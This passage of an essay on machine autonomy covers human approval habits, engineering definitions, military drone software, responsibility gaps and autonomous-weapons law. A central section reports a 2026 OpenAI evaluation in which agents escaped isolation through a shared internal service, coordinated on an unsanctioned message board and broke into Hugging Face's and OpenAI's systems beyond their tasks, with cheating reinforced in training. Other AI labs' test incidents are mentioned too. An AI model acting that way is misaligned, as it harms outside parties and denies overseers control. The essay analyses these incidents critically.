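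The testers had less to lose than people working on their own computers, so they may have been more careless. The result also supports a decision Anthropic wanted to make. Still, the gap is very large and is consistent with the worry that operators press a button reflexively. An agent that needs approval for every step formally has almost no freedom. But if the person approves everything unread, the agent in effect makes the decisions, and counting human approvals overstates human control.

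Under the new default, the agent is more autonomous from its user but not from Anthropic, whose program can still block it.

People also grant permission for reasons other than trust. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone in that position may stop approving each step because they don't have time.

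*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept less AI autonomy in work they were accountable for and more in demanding tasks. Those with more experience of AI and more tolerance for risk would also accept more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software workers, warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference and advises them to separate what an agent may do from what its user intended. For example, a user who lets an agent delete files may not want it to delete all of them.

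### Changing one thing at a time

Most of these studies observe people who chose their own model, task and settings, so it is hard to tell which of the three affected the results. Experiments can hold some of these factors constant.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) keeps the agent's behaviour the same and varies how people grant it permission. Every participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned task. Some participants approved each action, some set rules in advance, and others had a model decide which actions to refer to them. That model let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Because the agent's capacity is the same in every group, any difference between groups in what it gets to do comes from how people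 grant permission.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) kept the task the same and varied the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

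This was a small trial of a method, so the exact figure may not hold up. But it shows how results that people and models produce together can still be evidence about the models. Models were assigned at random, so they best explain the difference in speed between the groups.

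## Can a machine be autonomous in its own right?

If replacing one AI model with another changes how much people get done, the models must have some ability of their own. Several engineers define autonomy as such an ability. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) defines it as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its surroundings. An agent here is any machine or program that senses and acts, such as a chess robot or a driverless car.

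Sifakis divides this capacity into five functions, all inside the agent. When a driverless car meets a cyclist, for example, *perception* picks out the cyclist in the camera images. *Reflection* places the cyclist in a model of the street that the car keeps up to date. *Goal management* puts avoiding a collision ahead of arriving on time, and *planning* works out when to brake. *Self-adaptation* changes how the car does all this as it learns, so it might leave more room where cyclists often swerve.

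Planning is the easiest of these to define precisely. Sifakis treats the surroundings as a set of possible states. The agent controls only some of the changes between states. A good plan reaches the target and avoids every bad state, whatever uncontrollable changes occur.

Suppose a drone is circling 15 minutes from its base with 40 minutes of fuel, and a headwind could add up to 10 minutes to the flight home. The bad state is running out of fuel in mid-air. To avoid it, the drone has to turn back with 25 minutes of fuel left, so it can stay for another 15 minutes. If its own computer works this out and turns the aircraft round, the crew doesn't have to do anything.

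A thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another. Sifakis calls it automated but not autonomous, because its goals never change and its readings need no interpretation. But both of Bradshaw and colleagues' senses of autonomy fit it fairly well.

Sifakis allows that a person may perform some of the five functions, and the machine's level of autonomy rises as it takes them over. In a factory whose controllers follow fixed programs, human operators provide the autonomy. Someone who holds the joint view could accept all of this, except perhaps the assumption that handing a function to the machine is always an improvement.

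### Goals, interventions and an unknown drone

The control engineer Panos Antsaklis starts from something simpler, a system with goals and a control mechanism for reaching them. A thermostat has both, so on this approach the useful question is how much autonomy a machine has. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, surveys several attempts to calculate this, including one by Antsaklis that can take outside intervention into account. A measure by Meakin is easier to follow. In simplified form:

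**independence = (changes in the surroundings − interventions by a supervisor) ÷ changes in the surroundings**

Meakin's formula measures the autonomy a machine exercises, not its capacity for autonomy. A drone that meets 40 changes in wind, traffic or targets while its supervisor steps in four times scores 0.9. The score would be just as high if the supervisor had left and the drone had handled half of the changes badly.

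Michael Luck and colleagues set a much higher standard by requiring an autonomous program to generate its own goals. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ability to set one's own goals and values strong autonomy. Yamada's weak autonomy, the ability to choose only the means, is much the same as Castelfranchi's executive autonomy. A strongly autonomous machine would be the clearest case for the component view, since nobody could say that people had supplied its purpose. But the boundary between strong and weak autonomy is blurred. A robot ordered to tidy a flat may give itself the goal of opening a cupboard, and that goal is new only in a minor sense.

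Pittman is interested in machines that an observer meets without knowing who built them or what they are for, and the component view seems most natural for these machines. Soldiers who spot an unfamiliar drone know nothing about its operators or their orders, but they still want to know whether jamming its radio will stop it. That depends on what the drone can do once it is cut off, which its operators can't change after the jamming starts.

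### Autonomy "sold separately"

Military buyers also treat autonomy as something they can order. The Defense Science Board complained in 2012 that developers often left autonomy software until last, or assumed they could add it later without regard to the sensors, computing power and radio links it would need. The Board also planned to separate the software from the vehicle. The government would own the software, publish its interfaces so that any company could improve it, and supply it to whoever built the aircraft. This plan is compatible with the complaint, because the builder would still have to design the aircraft to meet the software's needs.

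The US Air Force now buys software in much this way for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports that the service put RTX Collins software on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on an Anduril aircraft. Both used common interfaces that the government owns.

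In June 2026 the Air Force ordered its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and their "mission autonomy" under separate contracts. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes the autonomy as "software sold separately." Six companies are eligible to sell it, and their software must be able to move from one type of aircraft to another. Three of the six are competing to deliver the first working version, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

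Software may soon do much more than steer the aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems already routinely fly mock dogfights within sight of each other, and fighting at longer range is the next step.

This competition applies the component view, and the Air Force could hardly run it if autonomy couldn't be specified or compared. But autonomy software can be a module without autonomy itself being one. The software gives an aircraft the ability to act only when the aircraft also has wings, sensors and fuel. Similarly, a new lens is a part that lets a camera take sharper pictures, but the sharpness isn't a part of the camera.

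So the board was right that autonomy isn't a widget, if a widget is a part that someone can hold or install. But autonomy could still be a feature of the equipped aircraft. To rule that out, defenders of the joint view would have to show that autonomy also depends on the crew.

The competition could help test this. Suppose the Air Force flew two companies' programs on the same aircraft with ten different crews. If one program did better with every crew, the software would be the obvious explanation. If the better program varied from crew to crew, part of what the Air Force was paying for would depend on its own people. The contracts seem to allow for that possibility, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software suits its users' needs and feedback. The Air Force also calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous" and describes their work with crewed fighters as teaming.

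### What designers fix and what they don't

Critics of the component view often reply that a machine is only as independent as its designers made it. The Defense Science Board told anxious commanders that the software of autonomous systems "embodies the designed limits" on what the computer may do. Johnson and Verdicchio likewise hold that autonomous machines are "bounded by their programming – even when they learn". This reply combines two claims, that designers fix how independent a machine is and that its behaviour stays within what they programmed.

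The claim about independence is doubtful even for simple machines, because users change permissions long after the design is finished. Pittman adds that a system in use may show more or less autonomy than its designers stated.

The claim about behaviour has two meanings. It could mean that a machine does only what its code and hardware make possible, which is true of every machine, including those that have gone wrong. Or it could mean that a machine does only what its designers intended, which would be reassuring if it were true. The two meanings nearly coincide for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can do very little. They diverge when a machine can combine simple actions freely, because its designers fix the actions but not the combinations.

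If an agent can choose among 20 commands at each step, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to take ten steps. A designer might approve each of the 20 commands without knowing that one particular sequence causes serious harm. The Defense Science Board warned of a version of this problem. Military testers were used to checking every requirement along every path through a program, but autonomy software would face too many conditions to list. If testers can't list the conditions, "designed limits" are partly limits that the designer hopes the system will stay within.

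Learning widens the gap between what a machine can do and what its designers intend. Johnson and Verdicchio describe an experiment in which Google trained robot arms to open a door. The engineers supplied rough instructions, the computer varied each movement slightly at random, and the system kept the variations that worked best. The engineers chose the arms and the measure of success, but nobody chose the final movement. In this case, the hardware still limited the robots to learning arm movements.

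The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a harder case, in which a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping and then collides with a small child. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the designers should also have given the robot the goal of avoiding obstacles. That is good advice, but it works only for dangers that somebody foresees. The dog was acting within its programming when it hit the child, even though its designers never intended it to do so.

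Developers train a modern AI model by giving it many tasks, scoring its attempts, and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write the resulting rules themselves, and they can't simply read them from those numbers afterwards. If a model cheats and still gets a high score, training makes cheating more likely, even if the company's written policy forbids it.

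A model can also learn how independent to be. Training affects how readily it asks for help, gives up on a task or looks for a way round an obstacle. Designers influence these tendencies, as parents influence a child's habits, but they have far from complete control over them.

### The July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran many agents on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents bypassed this isolation, communicated without permission, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI itself and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

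OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that this was outside their assigned tasks. They joined mainly because they expected the results to be useful to the group, and because they tended to help other agents.

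Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents couldn't do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. The agents wanted to know how the test was scored because they believed that a correct answer wouldn't count unless they had found it in the approved way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were found, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

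Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and used AI models, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, they couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. Their percentages are therefore approximate. The basic facts are much more certain, because OpenAI admits them even though doing so was against its interests.

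How training contributed is less certain, because the investigators didn't study it and the account comes from OpenAI. The company found that a related kind of cheating had become more common during a training run used in developing the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed". It also believes that unauthorised communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together when permitted. If that is correct, the models applied a skill outside the setting their designers taught it for, a possibility that the claim about programmed limits leaves out.

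The incident also complicates the choice between the two views. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. That looks like a property of the group rather than of any one agent, as the joint view would predict. But the group contained only machines, and it was autonomous from the staff who had set it to work.

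Some of the agents also stopped their own tasks and started gathering whatever might help the group. This goes beyond choosing the means to a given goal, but it falls short of Yamada's strong autonomy because the new goals still came from the aim of passing a test that people had set.

### People chose the conditions

Supporters of the joint view can point in reply to what people at OpenAI did. The company chose to set hacking tasks, some of which may have had no solution. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to see everything the models could do, and it gave them access to a shared internal service that turned out to be a way past the isolation. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI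 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident. In Khlaaf's view, describing the models as autonomous lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products sound more powerful.

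Khlaaf may well be right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, but that doesn't show that the models had no autonomy. Suppose a dog goes through an open gate and chases a cat in the neighbour's garden. The owner should have locked the gate, but the dog's behaviour also helps to explain what happened, and obedience training could change that behaviour.

Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that no agent went rogue, because these systems are built to get round restrictions and break into servers. He is right about the skills involved, but OpenAI had told the agents to break into particular test programs, and they broke into another company. The agents chose their own means of pursuing a goal that people had given them. Justin Cappos, a computer science professor, describes this better in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* when he says that models will pursue an assigned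 goal by any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise.

Researchers could measure how much of the behaviour came from the model. Several models took the test, and OpenAI says that one internal research model drove most of the attack, while agents based on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. That suggests a difference between the models, but the agents behind most of the activity also did an unusually large amount of reasoning, which could explain part of the difference. To compare the models fairly, researchers would give each one the same tasks, access and reasoning allowance in a test environment with no route to the outside world, and count how many agents tried to leave it. Any remaining difference would come from the models, because the people and conditions would be the same.

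The answer affects how regulators respond. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the incident pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. They could easily neglect isolation and monitoring if they see only a rogue machine, and might never ask what the training had rewarded if they see only a careless company.

### Are the fears warranted?

The agents' autonomy had limits. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could cut off their access, and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority.

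But the agents broke several limits that people had deliberately set, and for some time nobody stopped them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the message board. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Even during this period, the Defense Science Board's assurance that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level" was technically true.

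The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom writes that Anthropic admitted to three cases, the earliest in April 2026, in which a model under test reached the internet and broke into someone else's systems. Haggstrom worries about people who dismiss the reports as lies because they are so sure that agents can't act outside their users' intentions.

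Pointing out that people chose the conditions explains why the limits failed, but it doesn't remove the fear that future limits will fail too. If safety depends on people choosing the right access, goals and monitoring every time, one bad choice may cause a failure, and the more a machine can do by itself, the more damage can follow before anyone corrects it. There are still remedies consistent with the joint view, and OpenAI has adopted some of them, including stricter isolation and more monitoring, but they aren't guaranteed to hold against agents that are good at finding gaps.

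How much fear is reasonable therefore depends on the machine, whatever people feel when they hear the word "autonomy". A drone that flies home when its radio fails has only a few possible actions and follows a rule that engineers wrote to select among them. The board was right to think that commanders had no reason to fear that it was beyond control. But some fear of an AI agent is justified, even when its makers are careful, if the agent has learned its behaviour, can write and run its own code and is connected to other computers.

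The Air Force's new combat drones could fall on either side of that line. Before choosing a supplier, the service should ask how much of each program's behaviour comes from training, what the aircraft could do if it did not follow its orders, and how long it would take someone to notice.

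## If autonomy is shared, who answers for what the system does?

A loitering weapon is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, is one example (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Suppose an army launches a similar weapon to destroy enemy air-defence radars. Engineers wrote the software that recognises radar signals, an intelligence officer listed the signals to look for, a commander chose the area, and a crew launched the weapon. Ninety minutes later it dives into the radar of a civilian airport, whose signal resembles one on the list, and kills two technicians.

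On the joint view, finding and destroying radars was a capability of all these people and the weapon together. Critics object that this leaves nobody to blame, because each person did only a small part of the job. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem among public officials in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands, so it can arise without a machine.

The component view has a similar difficulty. If the weapon chose the airport by itself, no court can punish it for that choice.

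It also matters what people want when they ask who will answer for the deaths. The technicians' families may want someone punished, or compensation. The army needs someone to find out what went wrong and fix it. Taking the punishment, paying the compensation and fixing the problem needn't all fall to the same person.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. We hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know roughly what it will do. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and it would make no sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility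 can't fill.

This gap hardly arises with the radar weapon because it follows a fixed list, which someone could have compared with the signals of nearby civilian radars. The gap would be much wider if the weapon went on learning in flight, but Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such a weapon would be illegal anyway. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, and nobody could properly test one that keeps changing.

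Weapons that are trained on examples before use and do not change afterwards are a harder case, because engineers can test them but may still miss unintended behaviour.

Johnson and Verdicchio reply that people's choices always lie behind a machine's behaviour. Somebody decided to let it learn, chose what it would learn from and released it, and investigators can trace those choices. That is true, but tracing a choice doesn't show that the person who made it was at fault. Nobody would blame the people who decided to put a radar at the airport, although their decision also contributed to the accident.

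*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses an idea that strengthens the reply. A very drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but we still blame them because they chose to drink knowing that they would have to drive. Similarly, a company that releases a machine it can't predict has knowingly taken a risk. It can answer for taking that risk even if it couldn't have foreseen the particular accident.

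This closes much of the gap, but not all of it. Engineers might test a machine as well as anyone could, have good reasons to release it, and still see it fail in a way nobody had imagined. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the law can still require someone to pay compensation. English law makes the keeper of a tiger liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper was careful, and legislators could treat the owners of unpredictable machines the same way. In war, Additional Protocol I already makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, though the state owes compensation only if it breaks the law.

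Woods and Hollnagel make the simpler point that only people can be "problem holders". The radar weapon has nothing at stake in the mission. If it hits an airport, that is a problem for the commander, the crew and the victims, and only people can take charge of dealing with it. This seems right, at least for the weapons that armies have now. It is also compatible with both views of autonomy, because even if a machine did a whole job by itself, people would still have to deal with the consequences, but it leaves open which people would have to do so.

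### Blaming the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, even if that person could do little to prevent the failure. This protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Suppose the launch crew had no way to call the weapon back. They also didn't write the signal list or choose the area, but they are the easiest people to blame because they pressed the button. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to question their display, had little more control.

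Responsibility was less clear when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety management and the company's failure to deal with people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

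It would be reasonable to blame both the driver and Uber. The driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because someone watching the road could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed intervention.

Flemisch and colleagues propose that people should be accountable for a situation only if they have enough ability, authority and autonomy to control it. Under this condition, many operators would not be accountable, including the launch crew, who could not check what the weapon had found. Attention would turn to the commander, who could have chosen a smaller area, and to whoever approved the signal list.

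Under this condition, however, an army could divide the work so finely that nobody had enough control to be accountable for anything. To prevent that, the people who organise an operation would need a duty to give somebody enough control, and would have to answer for it if they didn't.

### Definitions that describe the weapon

Most attempts to regulate autonomous weapons start by defining them. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A weapon counts even if an operator can override it. Lundgren and Wood point out that this kind of definition covers weapons that have existed for decades, including missiles that home in on radars, and even landmines.

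A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a similar description in September 2026, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The group's December 2025 draft specified that a weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets. On that reading, the radar weapon is autonomous even though an officer wrote its list.

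In the EJIL: Talk! article, Sari explains why the words "operating together" could cause trouble. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that the weapon could work without, such as a weather station that may help a missile battery. The group's chair said that the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor might find a target, another confirm it and a third machine attack it, and they might swap roles as the battle goes on, so nobody could say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the weapon.

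Even a definition that describes only machines raises the question of where to draw the system's boundary, as the joint view does. The boundary is wider in NATO's glossary, which, according to Lundgren and Wood, includes personnel in its definition of a weapon system where the system needs them for "self-sufficiency".

Lundgren and Wood want a basic definition of autonomous weapons that people can adapt to different purposes. They restrict it to machine-based weapons because the usual wording could include attack dogs or even soldiers. They also add "if properly functioning", so that a weapon doesn't fall outside the rules when it breaks. This matters for responsibility because investigators often deal with weapons that have malfunctioned.

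Users can then add details such as which functions are autonomous and whether the weapon attacks people or objects. The radar weapon would be described as an anti-materiel weapon that finds, tracks and attacks radars without human input as it does so. The details matter because a missile interceptor and a weapon that attacks people raise very different concerns, though both fit the basic definition.

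More demanding definitions of autonomy can help governments avoid scrutiny, because a strict enough definition excludes every weapon they have. Under British military doctrine, a system once had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" to count as autonomous. The same doctrine stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, and Lundgren and Wood think the definition was designed to support that statement.

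Lundgren and Wood also hold that machines carry out processes and don't make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. One can reject this claim and still accept their definition, but their position shows that locating autonomy in a weapon needn't shift responsibility to the weapon.

### Control over the whole operation

Another approach is to regulate how people control the use of force, whatever the weapon. Merel Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, criticises the debate for concentrating on the operator and the weapon at the moment of attack. Many people control an attack before it begins by setting its aims, choosing and checking targets, estimating the harm to civilians and deciding which weapon to use. A pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates from headquarters without seeing the target, in which case people outside the cockpit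 exercise most of the human control over the attack.

In *Human–Machine Autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber take something close to the joint view. They treat autonomy as an effect of how people and machines work together rather than a property of either, and ask which arrangements allow people to act responsibly. Both criticize autonomous weapons, so it is possible to hold the joint view without excusing anyone.

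Flemisch and colleagues extend the idea to organisations and whole societies. Like Firlej and Taeihagh, they separate direct control from indirect control, in which they include anything people decide beforehand, such as rules of engagement. They warn that indirect control weakens with time and complexity, until most people would no longer call it control. This is a useful corrective to Ekelhof's argument, because even an attack plan made by many people may no longer fit the situation when the weapon strikes.

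Firlej and Taeihagh also want regulators to focus on human control rather than on the meaning of autonomy. But control is difficult to define too. They note that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than control, because American officials thought "control" might imply constant human input. The usual phrase in the international debate is "meaningful human control". Lundgren and Wood cite Heather Roff's description of it as a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table, which may explain why it is vague.

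### One weapon, two tests

The radar weapon shows how much the choice of approach matters. The table applies two approaches to the attack on the airport, first the definition in Directive 3000.09 and then the account of control from Flemisch and colleagues.

| Fact about the attack | Directive's definition | Flemisch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon can choose and attack a radar after launch | Makes it autonomous | Matters, because people's decisions before launch must do most of the work |
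| The crew can't call it back | Doesn't matter, since weapons with an override also count | Matters, because nobody can correct a mistake |
| It struck 90 minutes after launch | Doesn't matter | Matters, because the situation may have changed |
| The signal list didn't exclude civilian radars | Doesn't matter | Matters, because the list was one of the army's main means of control |
| The commander knew that an airport was nearby | Doesn't matter | Matters, because the commander could have chosen another area |

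The definition is meant only to establish which weapons the directive covers, so it leaves out almost everything an investigator would want to know. Other parts of the directive deal with testing, training and human judgement.

Even the definition depends partly on how people use the machine. As Sari notes, the directive calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The radar weapon might fall into that category, with no change to the machine, if the crew launched it at one known site and used procedures that kept other radars out of its view.

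Sari thinks definitions should put more weight on how operators and machines divide the work, and uses an existing legal duty to show why. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. If the commander picks a particular radar, the planners can verify it before launch. But if the commander sends a weapon to find radars of a certain type, the particular target isn't known at launch.

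Sari divides the duty to check a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful and establishing which particular object it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that people must complete this check before they launch the weapon. Sari argues that they can't, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and so continues until someone or something has identified it.

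At the airport, the officer and commander had decided that enemy air-defence radars were lawful targets. The weapon detected the signal and selected one radar. But nobody had made sure that a signal match could reliably distinguish an enemy radar from a civilian one. Investigators can find and examine this specific failure without first settling whether the autonomy belonged to the weapon or to the whole operation.

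### Why the law may need to define the machine

A law on weapons may need to define autonomy by features of the machine, for much the same reason that motor racing has rules about engines. A lap time also depends on the driver, but officials can inspect an engine before the race without a theory of what makes a car fast.

States are supposed to review a new weapon while they are developing or buying it, when they may not know who will use it or where. A customs officer can inspect a weapon but not how it will later be used. Weapons also change owners, and a careful army's procedures don't go with them. A treaty banning weapons that keep learning in flight would have to describe the software, so that manufacturers know what they may not build.

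Someone who holds the joint view can accept all this. Lundgren and Wood distinguish definitions that try to capture what a thing really is from those that are useful for a purpose, and they mainly want the second kind. Lawmakers can define an autonomous weapon by what the machine does without taking a position on whether autonomy in general belongs to machines.

But a law that covers only the machine would be easy to evade. Suppose the manufacturer adds a screen on which the crew must approve each attack. The weapon now needs a person's intervention and may no longer count as autonomous. If the screen shows only "radar found", the crew will probably approve the attack on the airport, and they will be the obvious people to blame. To avoid creating this moral crumple zone, the law would also need rules about what the crew must be able to see and do, and about who is responsible for making that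 possible.

States haven't agreed on such rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from countries including the United States and Russia prevented a UN conference from starting treaty negotiations on 21 November. The experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

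The experts agree on how to describe the weapons but not on how people should control them. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that wording on human control was dropped from the text. Some references to control and judgement remained, but Türkiye said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that these create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.
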